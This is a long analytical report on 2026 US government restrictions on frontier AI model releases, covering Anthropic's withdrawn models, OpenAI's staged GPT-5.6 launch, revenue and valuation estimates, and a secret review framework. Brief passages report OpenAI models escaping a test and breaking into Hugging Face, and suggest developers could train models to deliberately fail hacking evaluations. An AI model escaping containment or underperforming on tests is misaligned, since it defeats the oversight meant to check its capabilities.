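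On Sunday, June 14, more than 100 security experts and executives, led by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, asked Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the controls. They argued that Amazon's researchers had only obtained help with ordinary defensive work, and that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Kimi could provide the same help. They considered Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to SC Media. They also thought the directive might help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic AI* (2026).

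The letter's signatories probably understated what these models can do. Epoch AI had estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, and Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. However, the case for withdrawing Fable 5 depended on how much of that skill users could reach despite the safeguards. According to the letter, Moussouris and Anthropic's tests, they could reach very little of it.

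Withdrawing Fable 5 therefore probably did little for security, and withdrawing Mythos 5 took a tool away from vetted defenders, including some in allied countries. Officials didn't have all this evidence on June 12, so a pause of a few days to check Amazon's report would be easier to defend. But Anthropic had already compared Fable 5 with other models by the night of the shutdown, and government testers could have repeated the comparison quickly.

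### Eighteen days of uncertainty

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Sacks wrote that the problem should be "easily resolved", but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could get around, which many security experts considered impossible. On June 18, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a way to judge how dangerous a given weakness was.

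On June 15, bets on Polymarket, a prediction market, implied a 59.5% chance that American customers would have Fable 5 back by June 22 and a 78.5% chance by July 1, according to CryptoSlate's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026). June 22 passed without a deal. By June 24, the implied chance of a return by June 30 was down to 41% (Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?*), although traders still saw an 88% chance by July 17.

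These odds are only a rough guide because little money was bet. Traders had bet about $147,000 on the question by June 15, and on June 24 the June 30 contract had attracted just $40 in a day. The firm FutureSearch was more pessimistic in *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). On June 18 its median date for the return was July 22, and it gave a 10% chance that the shutdown would last beyond January 2027. A customer deciding that week whether to rebuild a product around another model could not safely assume a short interruption.

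Mythos 5 came back first, after Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organizations from the license requirement on June 26. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use the model, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 stayed offline. Also on June 26, OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

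The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 was available worldwide by 3:30pm on July 1, according to 9to5Mac's *Claude Fable*. Customers had gone without it for between 18 and 19 days, and those who bought access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5, including for its foreign partners.

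According to The Next Web, Anthropic agreed in return to monitor and address security problems, tell officials about malicious use, and work on standards for later models. It also promised officials early access to any model that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. Anthropic would supply staff and computing power for the tests. Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had worked with government testers before. But a company that has just had its best model shut down will find it much harder to refuse a nominally voluntary review. One person familiar with the matter had already described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

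Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. This gives some support to Sacks's view that the company could have fixed the problem when officials asked. Yet Anthropic reported that the government's testers at CAISI had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

### The direct loss of revenue

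Anthropic has not published its sales of the two models, so any estimate of the loss is illustrative. Its preliminary revenue for the first half of 2026 was about $16.2 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold*, and the later prospectus gave almost the same figure. That is about $89 million a day, or $1.6 billion over 18 days. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have brought in 20% of this, or $320 million, and three-quarters of that spending moved to Anthropic's other models, the company lost about $80 million.

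The table varies both assumptions.

| Illustrative share of sales from the two models | Loss if 90% of spending moved to other Claude models | Loss if 75% moved | Loss if 50% moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $16 million | $40 million | $80 million |
| 20% | $32 million | $80 million | $160 million |
| 40% | $64 million | $160 million | $320 million |

A half-year average is too low for June because revenue was growing quickly. Second-quarter revenue of $11.5 billion averages $126 million a day, which raises the central estimate from $80 million to about $114 million. By August, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). At that rate the estimate would be $160 million, though this is probably too high for June.

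The loss also depends on prices, because Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus. If customers had moved three-quarters of their usage to Opus and needed the same number of tokens, Anthropic would have kept only three-eighths of the revenue. With the other assumptions unchanged, the loss would be $200 million instead of $80 million.

But 20% is a large share for models that had been on sale for less than four days. Most customers had barely started to switch, and FutureSearch noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's fast-growing programming tool, ran on models the order did not cover. Much of the loss would have been new business that Fable 5 might have won in the following weeks. A total loss between a few tens of millions of dollars and about $200 million seems reasonable.

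That is far below the $600 million suggested by the earlier illustration, in which a month's delay cost $1 billion. The figure is lower because Anthropic had other good models to sell. A developer with only one strong product would lose much more, as would Anthropic if an order covered all its models.

Anthropic's revenue shows no obvious damage either. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the company expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion (Fortune (2026)), and Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion even though the shutdown covered the last 18 days of the quarter. Revenue might have been higher without the order, but even a $200 million loss would have been less than 2% of the quarter's revenue.

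### Costs outside the sum

Customers who lose a model without warning may buy less from its developer for years. For example, if Anthropic permanently lost 1% of $65 billion in annual revenue, it would lose $650 million a year, several times the likely direct loss. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that similar government actions could recur and cause "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners, employees and investors, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk in a prospectus, so the warning does not show that customers left.

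Foreign customers had the most reason to reconsider relying on Anthropic, since Lutnick had aimed the order at them. Companies in allied countries such as France and South Korea learned that the US government could cut off their supplier in an afternoon. Asianet Newsable reported that the shutdown had revived calls for sovereign AI, meaning systems that a country controls itself. Building such systems takes years, so any sales lost to them would hardly appear in the 2026 accounts. American rivals would gain little from these customers, because the US government could restrict their models too.

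The interruption also cost customers money. A business that had built Fable 5 into its products had to find every system that called the model and switch it to another one. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check first whether their contracts, data rules or testing procedures allowed a substitute. A bank, for example, might have to test Opus 4.8 before using it for a task that the bank had approved only for Fable 5. If customers now keep a second supplier ready, they can leave Anthropic more easily.

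Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the company's best models. Those who needed Mythos 5 waited two weeks for the June 26 exemption, which did not cover Fable 5. At its first-half rate, Anthropic spent about $960 million over 18 days on computing for research and future models. If the restriction made that research 5% less productive, the company would have wasted about $48 million. The 5% is a guess, but it illustrates how a developer could lose almost as much in research as in sales. Senior engineers also spent part of June negotiating in Washington.

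Fable 5 came back slightly worse for some users. Anthropic admitted that the new filter blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead, so a customer who chose Fable 5 for difficult programming sometimes gets the weaker model. Anthropic planned to reduce these mistakes, but until it did, the order continued to make Fable 5 less appealing to programmers, who are among the company's most valuable customers.

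FutureSearch barely changed its central forecast for Anthropic after the withdrawal. It still expected the company to list its shares around December 2026 and to be worth about $1.1 trillion 90 days later. But the low end of its valuation range (the 10th percentile) fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, and its estimated chance of a listing before late May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%. After the government lifted the controls, the low end recovered to about $720 billion.

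The remaining $30 billion gap is hundreds of times larger than the direct loss of sales, but it is one forecaster's judgment about an unlikely outcome, and small changes in method could shift it by that much. FutureSearch's explanation is still plausible: the order was over, but investors now knew the government could switch off Anthropic's best product at short notice.

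## Late June 2026: OpenAI's staged release and the argument that valuations would fall

On June 24, 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that the Trump administration had asked the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of customers first. OpenAI agreed, and everyone else had to wait until July 9. This second intervention within two weeks made the order against Anthropic harder to dismiss as the result of a quarrel with one company, and some investors argued that every American frontier developer was now worth less.

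### The request and the customer list

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. It thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to vet each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI* reports that OpenAI presented its own plan for a staggered release a few days before the launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then phoned Altman and advised against even that until other agencies had agreed. The request itself came from the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy.

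Altman told employees in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026). He hoped for a wider release "a couple of weeks later". On June 26, about 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's API and its programming tool, Codex, but the model was not yet available to ChatGPT users.

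Accounts differ on how much power officials had over the list. Altman wrote of approval, but OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), mentioned only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reported that OpenAI supplied names and the government gave feedback. No law required OpenAI to act on that feedback, but Lutnick had threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to treat an objection as a refusal.

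Officials worried that the new model had hacking skills like those of Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's own tests partly supported this concern. The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while writing about a third as many tokens. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI placed it below the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework.

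The preview also covered two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna, for which the security case for holding them back was weaker. OpenAI described Terra as about as good as the existing GPT-5.5 at half the price, so holding it back mainly delayed a price cut. Officials still had some reason to test all three versions, because they all did better at building exploits when they had more time to reason.

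OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It did not want this process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from ordinary users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It accepted the preview as the quickest way to a general release. It also wanted to learn during the preview whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work, but it would learn much less about that from 20 companies than from millions of users.

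The government's testing body, CAISI, examined the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI its approval. OpenAI announced the same night that it would launch all three versions publicly on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began.

A White House official denied that there had been any approval, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted". That was legally correct, since the June executive order did not authorize licensing of new models. But OpenAI had waited for the government's tests on terms it disliked. Fortune (2026) described the system as essentially a licensing regime that the government denied having, with rules that officials seemed to make up as they went along.

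The government was probably not responsible for all 13 days. Roytburg and Nolan reported that human testers would spend two more weeks looking for weaknesses before the general launch. The vetting added little to the wait if OpenAI would have done this work anyway, although it still determined who could use the model in the meantime. If OpenAI scheduled the work only because it had to wait, the government caused most of the delay. Lutnick's call may also have delayed the start of the preview.

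### Did American developers stop launching models?

Dean Ball, who in May had proposed a short voluntary review, thought the administration had created a licensing system without deciding what a developer must do to get a license. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he predicted that officials would say "no" to every request to release a model to the public until they were reassured by some safety standard. Ball was about to join OpenAI, as FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) had announced, though he wrote that the essay did not represent the company's views.

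If officials had turned down every request, launches of the most capable models would have stopped. Ball was predicting that American developers would freeze their launches, not reporting that they had done so in June. His prediction proved too pessimistic. Fable 5 returned on July 1 and GPT-5.6 followed on July 9, although the government had not published a standard for either.

Brevix's *AI / LLM Intelligence Briefing* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released little between June 10 and June 20, but Elon Musk's xAI shipped a large coding model during that time. On June 22, OpenAI launched the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted security organizations, according to Build Fast with AI (2026). The model specialized in the skills that worried officials. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, a model for everyday work, on June 30, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big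 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026).

A government freeze in June is a poor explanation for the delay of Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro, although that model is the best candidate for a frozen launch. Google missed its promised June date, and a spokesperson confirmed that the company was talking to the government about testing. But eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It's Still Not Here* cited a Bloomberg report that attributed the delay to the model's coding skills, which disappointed Google even after it refreshed the training data in late June. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reports that the flagship had still not been released on September 3. By then, GPT-5.6 had been on general sale for eight weeks.

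The known effects of the June interventions are the withdrawal of two models and the staged release of one model family, considerably less than an industry-wide freeze. Developers may also have postponed other launches without announcing it.

### "Hugely bearish"

David Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic two weeks earlier, now objected. A year before, Trump had declared that America would win the AI race by favoring innovation, and Sacks warned on X, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." He worried about China, whose developers did not have to wait for Washington. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported comments from him and several investors and executives.

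The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the news "hugely bearish" for investors and expected "re-rating pressure". A re-rating is a change in the price investors will pay for each dollar of a company's expected profit. A developer could therefore lose value even if its sales did not fall, because investors became less sure of its future. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said, "This is how you crash the U.S. AI market".

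Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud storage company Box, considered the change one of the most important in AI in four years. He described "constant leapfrogging" among developers, in which each new model overtakes a rival's and the pressure to respond drives progress. A release process that slows one developer can keep it from taking the lead, and slowing all of them weakens the pressure to respond.

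Others in the industry wanted the government involved but disliked how it was acting. Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga and an investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but complained that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, said the government's involvement was "super important" if it balanced safety with broad access.

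Ball gave the most detailed financial argument. He said that a delay uses up weeks of peak earnings, and that the industry was building data centers for a worldwide market. Nobody, he argued, would spend $100 billion on a data center to serve a hundred approved companies. He warned that if investors stopped believing in the worldwide market, the damage could spread to the energy and manufacturing companies that were expanding to supply the data centers.

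Neither Kedrosky nor Ball estimated how far valuations might fall. The size of any fall depends heavily on whether a delay postpones profits or eliminates them, and on whether it happens once or remains a permanent risk.

### The cost of one month

Take an imaginary developer worth $1.5 trillion, whose investors require a return of 12% a year. Suppose a review pushes every future dollar of its profit back by one month and changes nothing else. The new value is:

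V_new = V / 1.12^(1/12) = 0.991 V

The company loses about 0.9% of its value, or $14 billion. A permanent rule that delays every model by a month costs no more than this, because the delays don't add up as long as the developer starts work on the next model on schedule.

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in its March funding round, which is the best available starting point for a real company. At the same discount rate, delaying all its profits by 13 days would reduce that value by about $3.4 billion. This probably overstates the loss from postponed profit alone, because OpenAI kept selling its older models during the preview.

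A delay costs much more if it shortens a model's lead than if it only postpones the revenue. Suppose a model with a six-month lead earns its developer $600 million a month more than the older models would have. If the release date of the model's successor is fixed, a one-month delay costs $600 million, a sixth of the $3.6 billion total. If the developer still received the whole $3.6 billion, but a month late, the delay would cost only about $34 million.

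Losing one month of one model's premium has little effect on a company worth $1.5 trillion, but the effect is much larger if every model loses a month to rivals that don't have to wait. If these premiums account for half of the company's value, losing a sixth of them reduces that value by a twelfth, or $125 billion.

The cost is therefore close to $14 billion if every serious rival also has to wait, and closer to a sixth of the premium if only one developer has to wait. The second case better fits Levie's description of leapfrogging.

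GPT-5.6 was an intermediate case. Its 13 days in preview were about 7% of a six-month premium period, but Anthropic's best general-use model was also offline for the first five days. For the next eight, Anthropic could sell Fable 5 worldwide, while OpenAI could offer GPT-5.6 only to customers on its approved list. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens and Sol cost $30, so some customers who would have switched to Sol probably kept paying Anthropic a little longer. For an investor such as Pincus, who owned part of both companies, Anthropic's gain offset some of OpenAI's loss.

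### Why unpredictable orders can cost more

A permanent risk needs a different calculation. If a company's cash flow grows at the same rate every year, forever, the sum of all its discounted future cash simplifies to next year's cash flow, CF, divided by the gap between the discount rate, r, and the growth rate, g. Now suppose that each year there is a chance, h, of a government order that permanently destroys a share, L, of the company's value. On average, the risk takes away hL of the value each year, so the formula becomes approximately:

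V = CF / (r + hL − g)

Suppose the company expects $60 billion in cash next year, with r at 12% and g at 8%. Without the risk, it is worth $60 billion divided by 0.04, or $1.5 trillion. If h is 5% and L is 10%, then hL is 0.5%, and the value falls by $167 billion, or 11%, to $1.33 trillion. That is about 12 times what the company would lose if all its profits were delayed by a month, even though the government would intervene only once every 20 years on average.

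The risk has the same effect on the formula as adding half a percentage point to the discount rate. For an order against a single company, however, hL represents lower expected growth, not a higher required return.

The result is very sensitive to the gap between r and g, because half a point is an eighth of a 4% gap but only a sixteenth of an 8% gap. The table keeps the yearly chance of an order at 5% and varies the other assumptions.

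| Illustrative gap between r and g | Fall in value if an order destroys 1% | Fall if it destroys 10% | Fall if it destroys 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4% | 20% | 43% |
| 4% | 1.2% | 11% | 27% |
| 8% | 0.6% | 5.9% | 16% |

The 11% figure may be too high. No company can grow at 8% forever, because it would eventually outgrow the economy, and a lower long-run growth rate widens the gap. A 10% loss is also far larger than any loss in June. Even the highest plausible estimate of Anthropic's direct loss, about $200 million, is roughly 0.02% of the $1.1 trillion that FutureSearch expected the company to be worth. An order would have to drive away customers permanently or close off foreign markets to destroy a tenth of a developer's value.

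The formula also assumes the risk is permanent. If clear rules removed it after three years, with the other numbers unchanged, the expected loss would fall from $167 billion to about $22 billion, or 1.5%. On these assumptions, shareholders would gain about $145 billion from a credible promise to replace improvised orders with settled rules. Ball compared AI with the cryptocurrency industry, where even committed libertarians came to prefer predictable regulation after the Biden administration's crackdown.

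Uncertainty can be expensive even if it doesn't increase the average delay. The average wait is 30 days under a rule that holds every model for 30 days, and also under a system that releases most models immediately but holds one in six for 180 days. A developer whose premium lasts six months loses a sixth of it on average under either system.

The developer can prepare for the first system, however, by running its own tests during the review and giving customers a firm date. Under the second system, it might reserve computing power for a launch and then leave it idle for months. Customers who can't rely on the date may pay for a second supplier or refuse to sign a long contract. These costs fall on every launch, including the five out of six that go ahead on time.

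Clear rules also have a drawback. Siméon Campos, an AI startup founder, told Axios that developers could "game" the benchmarks that regulators use. A developer that knows the questions in a hacking test can train its model to fail them without making the model any safer. Regulators can publish the limits and deadlines but keep the test questions secret, as Samuel Hammond had suggested for the executive order. Predictability alone isn't enough, since a fixed two-year wait would be predictable but would still ruin most frontier models commercially.

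### How control can raise a valuation

The calculations so far count only the costs of controls, but controls can also make an established developer more valuable, for example by keeping out competitors. *The State has entered the Model Loop*, an investment commentary by peteridah, argues that access to the market is becoming part of a company's "moat", its lasting protection from rivals. Political relationships and the staff to handle official reviews become more valuable when the government influences who may sell a model and to whom.

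Testing is a small part of this barrier. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attempts to break GPT-5.6's safeguards. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is about $1.4 million, which a well-funded newcomer could easily afford. Waiting to release its model would hurt the newcomer more than paying for the tests. OpenAI had older models to sell during the preview, but a company whose only product was held back would earn nothing and still have to pay its researchers.

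If barriers like these lengthened a model's premium period from six months to seven, they would offset the loss from a one-month delay. A longer premium period is plausible only if the excluded competitors have no other way to reach customers, but foreign developers of open-weight models do have another way. Customers would largely pay for the higher profits that came from weaker competition, so a rise in the company's value would not show that the controls were good for the country.

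Shareholders might gain more if controls prevented a disaster, because a major attack carried out with an AI model could lead Congress to impose much harsher rules on the whole industry. Ball wrote that people in AI policy had wanted to alert the government early so that it would not overreact once serious risks appeared.

The formula for unpredictable orders can show when this protection is worth its cost. Suppose that without controls there is a 3% chance each year of a disaster whose political consequences destroy 30% of the company's value. That adds 0.9 points to the denominator and lowers the imaginary company's value from $1.5 trillion to $1.22 trillion. Now suppose government controls cut the yearly chance to 1% but introduce the half-point risk of a damaging order. The two risks together add 0.8 points, and the company is worth $1.25 trillion, about 2% more than without controls.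 If the controls cut the chance of a disaster only to 2%, the company is worth $48 billion less than without them.

Nobody knows these probabilities well enough to say which case is more realistic, but the example shows why a shareholder might reasonably support some control. A developer can't get the same protection just by being careful itself, because a disaster caused by a rival's model could bring the same harsh rules. The protection is weaker if the disaster is likely to involve a foreign open-weight model that American controls don't reach.

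Testing could also make customers more willing to buy. Ball favored independent auditors, whom the government might license, to check whether developers follow their own safety plans. He expected that few large corporations, and none in regulated industries, would use models from a developer without an auditor's certificate, and that such a developer would struggle to get insurance. A certificate could also protect its holder from some lawsuits. A bank that now spends months examining a model might finish sooner if it could rely on a respected auditor's report.

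The June process gave OpenAI very little of this benefit. A White House official denied that the government had approved GPT-5.6, so the company could hardly advertise its approval, and there were no published criteria for customers to check. Greater trust would have to raise the company's cash flow in every year by 12.5% to offset the 11% loss in the earlier example. That is a lot to expect from a certificate, though a certificate might offset a smaller loss.

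### What share prices could show

We can't use share prices to measure how much value the June interventions destroyed, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded. Private sales of their shares are too infrequent and secretive to provide a reliable price for a particular day. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation dated from March 31, almost three months before the staged release. Some investors in the two companies were publicly traded, but their share prices offer only indirect evidence.

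The order reached Anthropic after the American stock market had closed on Friday, June 12, so stock prices could not react until Monday, June 15. Amazon and Google both owned part of Anthropic, but they also had huge businesses of their own. Suppose one of them was worth $2.5 trillion and held a $100 billion stake. If the order lowered Anthropic's value by 11%, that company's shares should have fallen by about 0.4%, too little to distinguish from an ordinary day's movement.

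SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, was much more exposed to OpenAI. Its stake was worth about $110 billion at the March valuation, according to Oninvest. On June 26, the first trading day in Tokyo after news of the staged release, its shares had their largest intraday fall in more than three months, Quartz (2026) reported.

That fall is weak evidence for Kedrosky's view, because the press had also reported on June 25 that OpenAI might delay its stock market listing until 2027, and an event study cannot separate the effects of two pieces of news that reach investors at the same time. Quartz attributed the fall to the possible delay. Hiroki Takei, a strategist at Resona Holdings, said the delay dampened hopes that a listing would give SoftBank's stake a public price.

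Japan's Nikkei index also dropped about 4% that day and South Korea's Kospi about 6%, according to Morning Sun. A researcher would normally subtract the part of SoftBank's fall predicted by its usual relationship with the market. But SoftBank is a large part of the Nikkei, and technology shares led the decline. If worries about AI policy helped push down the whole index, this subtraction would remove some of the effect the researcher wanted to measure.

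SoftBank's shares were also unusually volatile. By June 10, before either intervention, they had lost a fifth of their value in five days. Oninvest linked that fall partly to doubts about OpenAI's prospects after Anthropic's recent advances, including the launch of Fable 5. If the staged release had lowered OpenAI's value by 11%, SoftBank's stake would have lost about $12 billion. If SoftBank was worth, say, $250 billion, that would be a fall of about 5%, not much more than its average daily loss during those five days.

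Even a clear lack of reaction would not prove that investors thought release controls were harmless. After the order against Anthropic, they may already have expected the government to intervene again, and an event study measures only the reaction to unexpected news. They may also have expected the restrictions to be brief. Ball, who thought a market panic was possible, noted that investors tend to play down this administration's abrupt policy changes. Investors who expected the June restrictions to be brief would have been right, since both ended in less than three weeks.

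## July to October 2026: government say over access and an unpublished framework

By July 9, 2026, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were both on general sale, but the government kept a say in who could use the next models first. In August it completed the review framework that Trump had ordered in June, showed it to invited companies and declined to publish it. Uninvited developers could not find out whether the framework covered their models.

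### Who chooses the first users

CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported on July 17, citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials had begun deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest models. Previously, Anthropic had picked the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had run a similar program, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. Both companies had often included large business customers. One of the sources said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners in future rollouts.

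A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases. The official said that testing was voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the ...".

Both accounts could be accurate. As of mid-July, no known order stopped developers from choosing their own customers, but after the June shutdown few developers would have ignored an official's objection to a customer.

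Later events only partly support CNBC's report that the administration's moves had left the future of Glasswing and Daybreak in doubt. OpenAI used Daybreak for its next major launch, in September. According to Fortune (2026), it declined to name the organizations that first received the model's full hacking abilities, so outsiders can't tell whether officials had approved those organizations.

Critics worried about favoritism more than delay. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute had warned in June that officials could use such discretion against companies in conflict with the administration (WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026)). The Center for American Progress imagined a president who gave the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refused it to the Democrats, or who held up one company's model while letting a competitor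 his family had invested in go ahead. It offered no evidence that either had happened, but objected that under secret rules nobody outside would find out.

### A clearinghouse for software flaws

On July 14 the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that Trump's June order had called for. Treasury, the Pentagon and the cybersecurity agency CISA run it with private companies. AI companies, or others using their models, search important software for flaws. Software companies write the patches, and operators of critical infrastructure install them. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had begun collecting flaws and ranking them by urgency, using the government's existing powers and resources.

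Ranking could help with the backlog that Project Glasswing created, since open-source maintainers were short of people to check reports, but someone would still have to write the patches. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) noted that the announcement did not specify what software companies and infrastructure operators would commit to doing about the flaws. The announcement also left out who could join and how long members would keep a flaw secret before warning others. A long period of secrecy gives members time to repair their systems but leaves other users of the same software unaware that they are exposed.

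An anonymous source told CNBC that Gold Eagle would also let the White House decide which companies could use new models. The official announcement doesn't mention this power. Even without it, companies need access to a new model before they can use it to search for flaws, so if officials choose those companies, they also choose some of the model's first users. A bank or software company could then gain a commercial advantage from a program intended for security.

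### What is known about the framework

The administration finished the framework on schedule by August 1 and presented it at a staff-level White House meeting on August 4. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The government has not released a list of signatories.

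Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who described the meetings to Axios. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It keeps the June order's 30-day limit on government access. Officials from several agencies share the review, and no single office is in charge.

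Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the public version. This makes the test more accurate, because an early version may lack some of the final model's skills or safeguards, but it also makes a delay more likely, because the review starts later. In the earlier example of a developer that tests its own model for 40 days, a 30-day government review that began on day 5 caused no delay. If the developer submits a nearly finished model on day 30, the review ends on day 60 and the launch is 20 days late.

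During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it, and employees would have only limited access. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own. There is a security reason for such a limit, because in July OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

But developers also use their new models for programming and research. If the 5% loss in Anthropic's research productivity from the earlier illustration lasted 30 days instead of 18, it would cost about $80 million. A developer could incur this loss even if its launch went ahead on time.

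The June order classified the test of cyber skills and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework itself. A White House official told Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Officials had also directed CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

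Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation requested a copy of the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. In September, more than 25 groups from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking for the text.

The framework was still secret on October 13. Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, listed the main unknowns in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* (2026), published by Lawfare. The unknowns included which models the framework covers, who has access to its text, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

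### How long a review takes

Because the rules are secret, launch dates are the best available guide to how long a review lasts. OpenAI first showed GPT-5.6 to officials about six weeks before the model's general release on July 9. Its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, came out after the framework was complete.

OpenAI itself chose to slow Astra's release. On August 7 it announced that it would hold the model back until it had suitable safeguards, because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its own safety rules. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). The company had also paused work after the Hugging Face break-in, though Astra was not involved. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release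 over several weeks to strengthen and test its protections.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3 to a limited set of organizations in the Daybreak program. It promised access to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers, including the US government, had access to the most powerful hacking features.

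The limited launch came 27 days after OpenAI announced the slowdown. If officials began testing on or after August 7, their review was shorter than the 30 days the framework allows. But neither side has disclosed when the government got access, and testing could have started earlier. OpenAI was strengthening its safeguards over the same weeks, so the review may have added nothing to the wait. Astra's review appears to match the case in the earlier illustration where the review overlaps with the developer's own tests.

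The day before the launch, Sam Altman called the government's review a "productive process" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)). He had little encouragement to complain, since he was on stage with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had ordered the June controls on Anthropic. Still, OpenAI had publicly objected to the GPT-5.6 process in June, so the change of tone is some evidence that the second review went better.

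Astra is also an unusually bad case for measuring what control costs, because its developer thought the model was dangerous and wanted more time. A better test would be a model that its developer considered ready to sell but officials did not.

### The same review for a large and a small developer

Some review work costs about the same whatever the size of the developer: setting up secure computers, answering officials' questions, keeping the access records and checking the legal terms. Suppose this work costs $3 million per model. The table compares two imaginary developers, using invented figures.

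| Illustrative figures | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $60 billion | $100 million |
| Cost of one review | $3 million | $3 million |
| Review cost as a share of yearly revenue | 0.005% | 3% |
| Time needed to take in $3 million | 26 minutes | 11 days |
| Monthly revenue from existing products | $5 billion | $8.3 million |
| Monthly spending | $4 billion | $15 million |
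| Change in cash during a 30-day wait | Gains $1 billion | Loses $6.7 million |

The wait hurts the small developer more than the review. If it has $60 million in the bank, the review and one extra month without the new model use up $9.7 million, or 16% of its cash. The large developer can cover all its costs with a few minutes or hours of sales. It would lose more in dollars if the review kept its researchers from using the model, but even the $80 million in the earlier example would be 0.13% of its yearly revenue.

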